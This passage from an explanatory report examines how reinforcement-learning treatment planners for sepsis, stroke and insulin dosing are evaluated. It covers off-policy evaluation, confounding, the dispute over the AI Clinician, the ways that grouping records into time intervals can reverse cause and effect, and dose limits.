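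FDA's 2008 decision makes sense on these terms. The simulator was the only basis for the first human trial, but FDA was deciding only whether a closed-loop study could begin, and staff in that study could watch the patients and treat low glucose at once. If a developer used the same simulations to justify selling a pump for people to wear while asleep, and the simulations were wrong, someone could die before anyone noticed.

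Developers sometimes read more into FDA's acceptance than that. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a reinforcement-learning insulin controller on ten simulated adults and ten simulated children from an open-source copy of the simulator, and cites FDA's acceptance as a sign of very high clinical relevance and reliability. But FDA accepted particular versions for a limited purpose, and its acceptance does not automatically extend to a copy with 30 patients or to a planner that may exploit the copy's errors.

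The 2023 guidance covers models built from physical or physiological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. A developer who trains a planner inside a neural network fitted to hospital records can still follow the same steps, but the independent comparison is harder because the network's errors matter most for untried doses, and real measurements are available only for the doses that doctors chose.

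## What can past records show about an untried policy?

A hospital's records show how patients fared on the doses their doctors chose. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how similar patients would have fared on the planner's doses, without treating anyone. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors, came from this method, as do most claims that a learned planner outperforms doctors.

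### Patients who happened to match

The AI Clinician's developers used a method called importance sampling. The analyst picks out patients whose doctors happened to do what the planner would have done, and gives each of them more weight the less likely the match was. A patient's weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the planner chooses treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors chose it. If the planner always picks the same dose in a given state, π is 1 for that dose and 0 for all others, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the doctors gave a different dose even once.

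Suppose treatment involves ten decisions, and at each one the doctors chose the planner's action half the time. The probability that a record matches the planner on all ten is then (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 records, about 10 match and get a weight of 1,024 each, while the other 9,990 get a weight of zero. If 8 of the 10 patients survived, the estimated survival under the planner is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

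Basic importance sampling can estimate survival at more than 100%. If 13 of 10,000 records match the policy, each with a weight of 1,024, and 10 of those patients survived, the estimate is 10 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 102%. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the total weight instead of the number of records and gives 10/13, or 77%. Its estimates vary less, but they are biased when few records match.

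In practice, doctors may agree with a planner much less than half the time. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, report that in 513 of the planner's 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the treatment it recommends. They offer this as evidence that the planner avoids treatments doctors almost never gave. But 5% agreement leaves very few records for evaluating the planner. At that rate, only one record in 8,000 would match its recommendations for three decisions in a row, and the average patient in their data went through about 14 decisions.

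### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size in the ten-decision example is 10, because ten patients have equal weights. Unequal weights reduce it further. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / 10,099, or about 4, even though all 100 patients contribute to the estimate.

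The effective sample size can fall sharply even when a planner makes few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a planner that made only two decisions about drugs after a stroke. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, equivalent to about 94 of 44,894 patients. Some treatments were rare. For example, only 2.5% of patients received an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) without a statin. Rhee suggests not relying on importance sampling when the effective sample size is below 10% of the records. If a study doesn't report the effective sample size, readers can learn little from a large number of admissions about how much evidence supports an estimate.

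### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates Q, the expected future reward if a patient in a given state receives a given treatment now and the planner makes every later decision. The analyst starts with the last decision and works backwards. The method doesn't need patients whose whole treatment matches the planner's choices.

Suppose treatment involves two decisions, each between drugs A and B. By the second decision, some patients are improving and others are getting worse. In the records, survival among those improving was 90% after A and 80% after B. Among those getting worse, it was 50% after A and 60% after B. The planner gives A to patients who are improving and B to the rest, so expected survival is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. Of the patients who received A at the first decision, 70% were improving by the second. If the planner starts patients on A, their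 estimated survival is therefore 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%. The 70% is calculated from everyone who started on A, whatever they received later.

With dozens of measurements per patient, there are too many possible states to list in a table, so the analyst fits a regression at each step. If the regression has the wrong form, its errors carry back into the estimates for earlier decisions. The regression also produces an estimate for a treatment even if nobody in the records received it. The method also gives wrong estimates if the state leaves out something relevant about the patient's past, as the FEAST calculation did.

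Some developers skip this step and report the value that the planner learned in training. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation scores a fixed policy, so it doesn't add the overestimates that come from picking the treatment with the highest estimated value.

### What has to be true

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, set out three standard assumptions behind both methods.

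Consistency means that a treatment in the records is the same treatment the planner would give. The AI Clinician's top fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so a patient who received 600 and one who received 3,000 count as having had the same treatment.

Overlap means that doctors had some chance of giving each treatment in each situation. The third assumption, sequential ignorability, means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patients would have fared under each treatment.

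The third assumption fails when the records omit a confounder. Suppose a drug has no effect. Of 1,000 severely ill patients, 40% die, and of 1,000 mildly ill patients, 10% die. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. Among the 1,000 treated patients, 320 + 20 = 340 die, and among the 1,000 untreated patients, 80 + 80 = 160 die. If the records don't include severity, the drug seems to more than double mortality.

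The analyst can correct for this only if the records show severity. If the doctors judged it by something nobody wrote down, such as the colour of the patient's skin, no calculation on the records can remove the false effect. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says the assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true and recommends treating most results of this kind as hypotheses.

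### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In February 2019, a few months after the AI Clinician's publication, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used weighted importance sampling to score a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, and in most of their runs it scored higher than the doctors. Since few doctors would leave every patient with septic shock untreated, this also casts doubt on the method's favourable score for the AI policy.

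Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for the no-drug policy comes only from the healthiest patients, those who never received either drug. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI policy's score, because that policy gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. If the bias had been strong, they said, the planner would have learned to recommend no treatment.

Correct weights are supposed to keep a no-treatment policy from looking better than it is because untreated patients were less sick. A very sick patient who went untreated should get a large weight to represent all the similar patients who were treated. But if the records contain almost no such patients, or don't show how sick they were, the estimate for the policy comes out too high. The estimate for the AI policy could be too high for the same reason wherever the doctors who agreed with it happened to have milder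 cases.

The reply is stronger on other points. Jeter and colleagues re-analysed only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs, and used their own model, so they could not show whether the original result was reproducible. They also presented one patient whose blood pressure stayed near 50 for more than ten hours while their planner's advice differed from the doctors'. As Komorowski and colleagues say, a single unusual case from a different model proves little.

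Komorowski's group also simulated 2.5 million hospital stays under the doctors' policy and predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. The close match shows that their model reproduces mortality under the doctors' policy, but, like the matched glucose curves in the previous section, it doesn't test a policy that nobody followed. The group agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly as a medical device.

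### Balance between treatment groups

Weighting also gives researchers a partial check for confounding. In the example of the useless drug, they can weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. A severely ill patient then counts 1.25 times if they got the drug and 5 times if they did not. After weighting, both groups contain the equivalent of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases, which statisticians call covariate balance, and mortality is 25% in both. If the groups' covariates still differ after weighting, the estimated treatment probabilities are wrong, perhaps because they leave out something the doctors knew.

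Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the sepsis problem as the AI Clinician's developers had defined it, with 25 treatments and up to 18 decisions. In patients set aside for testing, weighting made the groups more alike only for the first two decisions, which cover eight hours. When they considered only the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted for four decisions. With 25 treatments, there are 625 possible sequences after two decisions and 390,625 after four, so very few patients share any particular one.

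Two common ways of limiting extreme weights, capping them and rescaling them by their total (as in weighted importance sampling), falsely suggested that balance held up over time. After many decisions, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so patients count equally and the comparison is effectively unweighted. Rescaling had a similar effect once few patients remained in each group.

Spear and colleagues leave open whether confounding or a poor model of the doctors' choices biases these sepsis studies, or whether the check is too noisy for long treatments. Either way, an estimate for the whole 72 hours remains unsupported.

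### The stroke study

Rhee's study, posted in August 2026, shows how an apparent gain can depend on the reward. It used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals, and the main analysis covered the 44,894 patients treated after national guidelines changed in 2018. The planner chose among six strategies, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, during the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward was based on the patient's disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

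Fitted Q-evaluation scored the planner 0.0069 higher than the doctors. When Rhee added a penalty for getting worse within the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101, which looks statistically reliable (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167 in these units, so this gain is tiny, about 6% of a point per patient.

It also passed a common test for confounding, the E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Here it was about 18, though Rhee had to use a rough conversion to calculate it.

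Rhee suspected that the reward was measuring how sick patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 facts known before treatment, then rewarded the planner only for the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The planner gets credit if a patient expected to reach 4 ends at 3, but none if a patient expected to reach 1 ends at 1.

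| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| The same, plus early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, severity removed | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| The same, plus early worsening, severity removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
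| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, severity removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

Most of the benefit also vanished after the correction with a simpler statistical method that did not use reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of 32,583 patients, no treatment reduced further strokes significantly more than any other.

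The correction may remove some real benefit along with the effect of severity, and Rhee puts that loss at no more than 27%. Allowing for it, the gain would be about 0.0045, still under 3% of a Rankin point. The original three-month reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery. The corrected version leaves both out, which may explain part of the fall in the gain. The one-year comparison avoids this problem because its final reward had neither term, and there the gain disappeared.

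Rhee's explanation is also incomplete. A patient's severity on arrival is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting its predicted effect should not change the gap between the true values of any two policies. If the gap disappears, either fitted Q-evaluation had failed to separate severity from treatment, or the new reward had led the planner to learn a different policy. In both cases, the gain of 0.0101 is not good evidence that the planner would help patients.

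The study also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can improve stroke care. About 98% of the information about each patient stayed the same between the two decisions, so there was little for a sequential planner to learn. The hospitals were also specialist centres that followed guidelines closely, which left less room for improvement.

### Evaluation methods tested against known answers

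Rhee could not find out how patients would have fared under the planner. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick could check this in *EpiCare* (2024) because they simulated patients with eight artificial diseases, each with 16 possible treatments. They ran simulated randomised trials with 131,072 patients per disease, trained several planners on the results, and used five evaluation methods to predict each planner's score. Then they let the planners treat new simulated patients and compared the predicted scores with the actual ones.

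The table gives the typical error, in points, for three of the methods. For scale, on one of the diseases the best planner (CQL) scored about 79 points, and a policy that imitated the trial's treatment choices scored 24.

| Evaluation method | Imitation policy | CQL | TD3+BC, another planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 | 81.0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.7 | 36.2 |
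| Simple regression on outcomes | 12.3 | 106.4 | 50.6 |

The methods worked reasonably well only for policies close to the recorded treatment, and those policies least need evaluating. Weighted importance sampling did fairly well on the best planner and badly on another, and a developer working with real patients would not know which result to expect.

Conditions in EpiCare were favourable because treatment was randomised and each dataset was about 45 times as large as the largest real trial of this type, which had 2,876 patients. However, Hargrave and colleagues tested only a simpler regression, not fitted Q-evaluation, so their results don't directly count against Rhee's main method.

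They also found that records from consistent experts can be poor training data. One standard algorithm scored 77 after learning from randomised trial data and −60 after learning from the records of simulated doctors who nearly always chose what looked best. The doctors' patients did better than those in the trial, but the doctors' records gave the algorithm few examples of the alternatives to learn from.

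### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest recent case for learning from records, and it avoids several of these problems by addressing a narrower question. The study, called OVISS, covers patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Every hour, the planner decides only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines offer little direction on when to add it, and doctors vary widely, so the records contain many examples of both choices.

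The group trained the planner on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The planner recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did (median 0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). The planner scored better than the doctors under weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the planner recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

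The result was broadly consistent across three external datasets, so chance or a peculiarity of the California hospitals is less likely to explain it. Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for effects that shouldn't exist. For example, following the planner should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, and they found no significant link.

But an outside dataset can't rule out confounding that occurs everywhere. If doctors in all 227 hospitals respond to the same unrecorded signs, the same false effect will appear in every dataset. The E-value was only 1.46, so an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of following the planner and the risk of death by about half could explain the whole result. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly matter that much. Kalimouttou and colleagues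 also note that early vasopressin may reflect closer attention from staff, which could itself save lives.

The finding also depended on design choices. It was no longer significant when the group used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.

*OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website for intensive-care doctors, questions the planner's reward, which gave one point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death. If we ignore the reward's smaller terms, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. The appraisal adds that weighted importance sampling gives most weight to cases where the planner and the doctors agreed, which are probably the easy ones, and that the planner was not penalized for choosing treatments absent from the data.

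The Bottom Line is still enthusiastic about testing such a planner at the bedside with a doctor checking its decisions. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin showed no significant reduction in deaths, but they did not test this timing rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it. The records were useful here because they let the researchers turn a vague question about timing into a specific rule that a trial could test.

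### Moving to another hospital

A policy that works in one hospital may not work in another. In OVISS, doctors in the Pittsburgh hospitals typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6, and those in California at 0.14. The same recorded dose can therefore reflect different stages of illness or just different local habits. Hospital mortality also varied across the four datasets, from 28% to 44%.

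External tests also tend to leave out the hospitals with the worst data. When Komorowski's group prepared the second database for the AI Clinician, they found more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Many hospitals had not recorded the drug's infusion rate, so the group reasonably excluded those hospitals. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the planner would work there.

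A planner may also have less information in its new setting. For example, a system developed in intensive care might run in an emergency department before the blood results are back. Developers often handle this by deleting the missing variable from the training records. Kim and colleagues show that this biases the evaluation if the variable influenced the doctors' treatment choices. They instead let the planner use only what it will have at the bedside, but estimate the probabilities of the doctors' choices from the full records. In the importance weight, π then depends on the limited information and b on everything recorded.

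They also propose estimating how much value the planner loses without the variable, so a hospital can decide whether the measurement is worth waiting for. Their method assumes the original records contain every confounder, and it doesn't correct for differences in patients or equipment between hospitals.

### Reporting a range

When doctors rarely or never gave a treatment, the records can't support a single estimate of its effect, but they can sometimes support a range. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) works this out for ICU-Sepsis, a public test environment built from the same Boston database as the AI Clinician. The environment has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Doctors used only 2,238 of these more than 20 times, and its designers had to invent the consequences of the rest.

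The assumed effect of a rarely used treatment matters greatly. The default setting assumes that it has the average effect of the common treatments for patients in the same state, while an alternative setting assumes that it kills the patient.

| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they have an average effect | Highest survival the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
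| A learned planner that sometimes uses rare ones | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default setting, choosing treatments at random looks as good as the doctors' care. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing the full range of values for each policy and saying that one policy beats another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Only 6.6% of the comparisons that involve rare treatments pass this test. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones raises the share to 46.3%. But that assumption rules out finding a good treatment that doctors have overlooked, which many developers hope to do.

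The doctors' range is partly an artefact, because the environment omits what happened after their rare choices. A hospital already knows how many of its own patients survived, so it needs a range only for the planner.

The ranges in the table also leave out any error in estimating the effects of common treatments. Alif and colleagues tested their method on a sepsis simulator, where the correct answers are known. When they supplied the true effects of the common treatments, none of the method's 152,237 claims that one policy beat another was wrong. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, about one claim in ten was wrong. In one test, hiding whether patients had diabetes raised that share to 44%. They also calculated ranges that allow for estimation error with 95% confidence. With 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, these ranges covered at least 94% of all possible values,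 which was too wide to show that any policy was better than another.

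## How can the timing of records mislead a planner?

Off-policy evaluation depends on the order of events: a patient was in some state, a doctor gave a treatment, and a new state followed. In hospitals, these events are recorded at irregular times. A nurse may check glucose at 10:00 and 11:30 and then not until mid-afternoon, and may change the insulin a few minutes after any of these readings. Before training a planner, developers usually cut each stay into equal intervals and reduce each interval to one average reading and one dose. This loses the order of events within the interval, so a treatment can look like the cause of the problem that prompted it.

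### Why developers use equal intervals

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that every step lasts equally long. For example, the discount factor shrinks later rewards by the same fraction per step, whether the step took 20 minutes or five hours. Dividing the records into equal intervals also accounts for decisions that were never recorded, such as a nurse's decision to leave the pump alone after seeing a normal reading.

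*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained planners on health records, 43 of which grouped the records into fixed time intervals. The intervals ranged from ten minutes for ventilator settings to six months for breast cancer screening. The most common was four hours, which the AI Clinician used. Of the other seven studies, three had data that were already regular and three treated unevenly spaced visits as evenly spaced. Only one, the study of the warfarin planner described earlier, modelled the actual gaps between decisions.

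### A reading at 10:00 and more insulin at 10:10

Suppose a patient in intensive care is on an insulin drip.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Glucose is 130 mg/dL, with insulin running at 1 unit per hour |
| 10:00 | Glucose is 260 |
| 10:10 | The nurse raises the insulin to 4 units per hour |
| 11:30 | Glucose is 160 |
| 14:00 | Glucose is 120 |

A developer groups these events into four-hour intervals starting at 04:00, 08:00 and 12:00. Between 08:00 and 12:00, the average glucose is 210. The pump ran at 1 unit per hour for 130 minutes and at 4 units per hour for 110 minutes, so the average rate is 2.4 units per hour, although nobody chose that rate.

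The simplest method pairs the glucose readings with the insulin from the same interval. The planner is then trained on an example in which an average glucose of 210 was treated with 2.4 units per hour. This introduces look-ahead bias because the average includes the 11:30 reading, which the extra insulin had already lowered and which the nurse could not have known at 10:10.

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied this misalignment in sepsis planners in *Off by a beat* (May 2026). According to Frost and colleagues, the recommended correction is to take the readings from the interval before the treatment, so that the planner learns only from information that was available when the treatment interval began.

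| | Glucose before | Insulin (units per hour) | Glucose after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 260 | 4 | 160 |
| Readings from the same interval | 210 | 2.4 | 120 |
| Readings from the interval before | 130 | 2.4 | 210 |

The correction removes the look-ahead but places the 10:00 reading after the insulin, when it was actually taken before. In the corrected data, a patient's glucose therefore appears to rise from 130 to 210 after the patient received more insulin.

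The same thing happens with low readings. If glucose is 55 at 14:00 and the nurse stops the insulin at 14:08, stopping the insulin appears to have lowered glucose in the grouped data. A planner that learned from enough of these cases might give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already low.

Whether a pair is reversed depends on where the interval boundaries fall. If an interval had started at 10:05, the reading and the adjustment would have been in separate intervals, in the right order. If boundaries are placed at random, the chance that one falls between two events is the time between the events divided by the length of the interval. For events ten minutes apart, that chance is 1 in 6 with one-hour intervals and 1 in 24 with four-hour intervals.

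### How often real records end up reversed

To measure this, Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 patients on insulin drips in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used to develop the AI Clinician. A nurse or doctor raised the insulin after a glucose reading above 180 mg/dL in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 cases, staff reduced or stopped the insulin after a reading below 70 mg/dL, with a median delay of 8 minutes. The researchers then applied the corrected grouping, with intervals of one to four hours.

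In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the adjustment fell in the same interval, which reversed their order. The share rose with longer intervals. For a 14-minute delay, the rule of thumb above predicts similar rates of reversal, 77% with one-hour intervals and 94% with four-hour intervals. Staff responding within minutes is therefore enough to cause the reversals, without anything unusual in this hospital's data. The faster staff respond, the more often grouping gets the order wrong.

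Grouping also hid many episodes of high and low glucose by averaging them away, as can happen in the tube-feeding planner's reward. It also made separate insulin adjustments look like one decision.

### Averaging alone can reverse an effect

Researchers knew about this danger well before most of these planners existed. In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a measurement that behaved like a weight on a spring, and an action that pushed it. The action was more likely when recent measurements were low, much as a doctor is more likely to treat a patient who is getting worse. They recorded only a fifth of the measurements, averaged those over windows of 1, 10, 20 or 25 time steps, then estimated the effect of the action.

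When the action depended strongly on recent measurements, the models that averaged measurements over windows of 20 and 25 steps got the direction of the action's effect wrong. A model that used the exact times got it right. Averaging the measurements was enough to cause the error even in an easy test, where the models were given the exact time of every action and everything about the system except the action's effect.

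Schulam and Saria explain the error as a form of confounding. The exact value and time of a reading influence both the treatment and what happens next, and averaging discards that information. When the researchers made the treatment independent of earlier measurements, averaging over windows of every length gave accurate estimates. Unlike skin colour in the previous section, this confounder was in the original records, and the developer removed it by averaging.

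### What reversed records do to a planner

Frost and colleagues then tested how much this matters for treatment, using 30 simulated patients from an open-source version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. They modified the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours.

The group trained a planner inside the simulator to stand in for a doctor, stopping at about 70 to 80% of its best performance to leave room for improvement. Its treatment of the simulated patients produced 10 million recorded steps. The group made four versions of these records: one with the original timings, one that treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, one grouped into two-hour intervals, and one grouped into four-hour intervals. They trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded doses, while implicit Q-learning and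 conservative Q-learning look for better doses but stay close to what the records contain. The group trained each combination of algorithm and version 50 times and tested the results on six simulated patients kept out of training.

With the original timings, both Q-learning planners did much better than the stand-in doctor. Performance fell with ten-minute decisions, and fell further with two-hour and then four-hour intervals. Every planner trained on four-hour data did worse than the stand-in doctor, with returns up to 60% lower than with the original timings. Nearly all runs of behavioural cloning on grouped data ended early because glucose had dropped below 10 or risen above 600 mg/dL.

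More worryingly, grouping the records could also make the evaluation unreliable. The group used fitted Q-evaluation to predict each planner's performance from the records, then compared the prediction with the planner's performance in the simulator. For the two Q-learning planners, predictions were fairly accurate with the original timings and with ten-minute decisions. With grouped records, the predictions were 1.5 to 3 times the stand-in doctor's score, although the planners actually matched the stand-in or did worse. The evaluation repeated the errors from training because it used the same grouped records. A developer with only those records would have seen a large apparent improvement and might have asked for a clinical trial.

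The ten-minute version is a useful comparison because it contains no averages and so no reversals. Its planners still did worse than those with the original timings, probably because they had learned to expect a chance to correct every dose ten minutes later. A rate of 6 units per hour delivers 1 unit in ten minutes, but 12 units if nobody adjusts it for two hours. Expecting frequent corrections can't be the whole explanation, since these planners also did worse than expected when they could adjust every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting one long decision into twelve short ones gives small errors more chances to build up.

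### How far the result carries over

The group names several limits of its experiment. The simulator provided only glucose, insulin, carbohydrates and time of day. Real records contain many more measurements, which might make up for some of the information lost by grouping. In the simulator, the time to the next decision did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas nurses check unstable patients more often. The experiment also did not test planners that, like the AI Clinician, first model how patients move between states.

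The group tested the planners with a decision every ten minutes or at random gaps of up to two hours, but never every four hours, the schedule the four-hour planners were trained on. Some of those planners' losses may therefore come from the unfamiliar schedule rather than from reversed records. The losses might be smaller if a hospital ran such a planner strictly every four hours, but it would then have to leave each dose unchanged for four hours while the patient's condition changed.

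The 60% figure probably doesn't apply to other treatments. Insulin acts quickly and nurses respond to glucose within minutes, so a four-hour interval covers several rounds of cause and effect. For breast cancer screening, where decisions are months or years apart, a six-month interval may do little harm.

### Are shorter intervals enough?

If four hours is too long, shorter steps are an obvious remedy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, using the same training method and taking the readings from the interval before the treatment. They scored each planner on records grouped at all four lengths, because testing each one only on its own grouping would in effect give each a different test. For example, to score a four-hour planner on one-hour records,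 they repeated its choice over four steps.

The table gives results for the more stable of the two training methods. The score is estimated survival in percent, calculated by weighted importance sampling. The doctors scored 94.1.

| Step used in training | Score on 1-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Score on 8-hour records (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
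| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.1 (92.2–95.7) | 341 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.1 (92.5–96.0) | 327 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 92.7 (90.7–94.8) | 311 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

Sun and Tang conclude that planners trained with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall, but the evidence is thin. The intervals overlap heavily, a four-hour planner with a very small effective sample got the highest single score, and the pattern did not hold for their other training method. They also set the minimum effective sample size by hand.

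However, the table shows that shorter steps leave less usable data for evaluating a planner. An 80-hour stay contains 10 decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps, and far fewer records match the planner on all 80 than on all 10. The test set had about 2,760 stays, but the effective sample size on one-hour records never exceeded 50 for these planners.

The small differences in score between step lengths are not reassuring either, because all the scores come from grouped records, and the simulated trial showed that evaluation on grouped records can miss a large loss of performance. Shorter steps reverse fewer pairs, but even one-hour steps reverse most pairs when staff respond within 14 minutes.

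### Keeping the original times

The alternative is to use the actual time between decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. It treats the time until the next decision as part of the outcome. The algorithm adds up the rewards over that time and discounts them by the number of minutes that passed.

Someone still has to define when a decision took place. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) provide a public dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions in 12,209 intensive-care patients, and count every glucose reading as a decision point. They check the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the reading to 30 minutes after it, or until 5 minutes before the next reading if that comes sooner. If the rate changes by less than 0.25 units per hour, they record a decision to leave it alone. In the example above, this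 rule correctly matches the 10:00 reading to the increase at 10:10.

Some planners trained on this dataset discounted later rewards by 5% per decision, however long the decision lasted. Others discounted them by 0.1% per minute, which comes to 2% after 20 minutes and 26% after five hours. The inputs and recorded decisions were identical, but the planners' estimated values differed, and the planner with the highest estimated value discounted by the minute. These estimates came from fitted Q-evaluation, so they show that assumptions about time affect what a planner learns, but not that patients would do better.

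### Checks a developer can run

Before training a planner, a developer can do the easiest checks by repeating the three counts that Frost and colleagues made: how many readings share an interval with the adjustment they prompted, how many dangerous readings are hidden by a normal average, and how many intervals contain more than one adjustment. If most pairs of readings and adjustments share an interval, the developer should not train on data grouped that way.

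Next, the developer can test the trained model on an undisputed effect: with everything else equal, more insulin should lower the predicted glucose. If the prediction rises instead, the model has probably learned from reversed pairs or other confounding, and the developer should stop the project. Passing this check proves little about treatments whose effects are less certain, such as fluid in sepsis.

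The developer can also retrain the planner with every interval boundary moved by an hour, or with intervals of a different length, and count how often the recommended dose changes for the same patient at the same moment. The start of an interval has no medical meaning, so advice that depends on it can't be trusted. The main finding of the vasopressin study in the previous section did not hold when the steps were changed from one hour to two.

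The most important test uses records with their original timings, from patients whose data were not used to develop the planner. The developer replays each stay in order and, at every real decision point, gives the planner only what staff had recorded by that minute. Fitted Q-evaluation then estimates the planner's value using the real time between decisions. If the planner scores higher than the doctors on grouped records but not on records with their original timings, the grouping probably created the advantage.

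Insulin4RL makes this test possible for insulin drips, with some gaps. All its patients come from one hospital. Frost and Harris also excluded changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, so the dataset contains little evidence about the largest corrections. The time stamps also depend on accurate charting. If a nurse changes the pump in response to a glucose reading but enters the reading half an hour later, the original record shows the two events in the wrong order.

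If a treatment has a usable simulator, the developer can add irregular decisions there too, and compare predicted with actual performance. The simulated schedule should include the delays of a real ward. For example, nurses may not do a glucose check due at 02:00 until 04:00, while the pump keeps running at the last rate the planner chose.

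## How should physiological limits be built in?

Simulators, past records and time stamps can mislead a planner, so even a carefully trained one will sometimes choose a wrong dose. Developers can add limits to reduce the harm. A hard limit blocks an action. For example, an insulin pump with a programmed maximum of 10 units will not deliver 11, whatever its software calculates. A soft limit, such as a penalty in the reward, only lowers the action's score, so the planner may still choose it if the expected benefit is large enough.

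### What can be limited

| Limit on | What it prevents | What it misses | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single dose | Gross errors, such as a tenfold overdose | Repeated doses that add up | Pharmacists and doctors who know the drug |
| The rate of change of a dose | Sudden swings in a fast-acting drug's effect | A slow climb to a dangerous dose | Doctors and nurses who adjust the drug at the bedside |
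| Cumulative exposure | Build-up of a drug or of permanent damage | Harm from one large dose early on | Specialists in the organ at risk, using long-term follow-up |
| A body value, such as glucose | Dangerous readings, if the planner can influence them in time | Harm that the reading does not reflect | The patient's own doctor, within a range the hospital approves |
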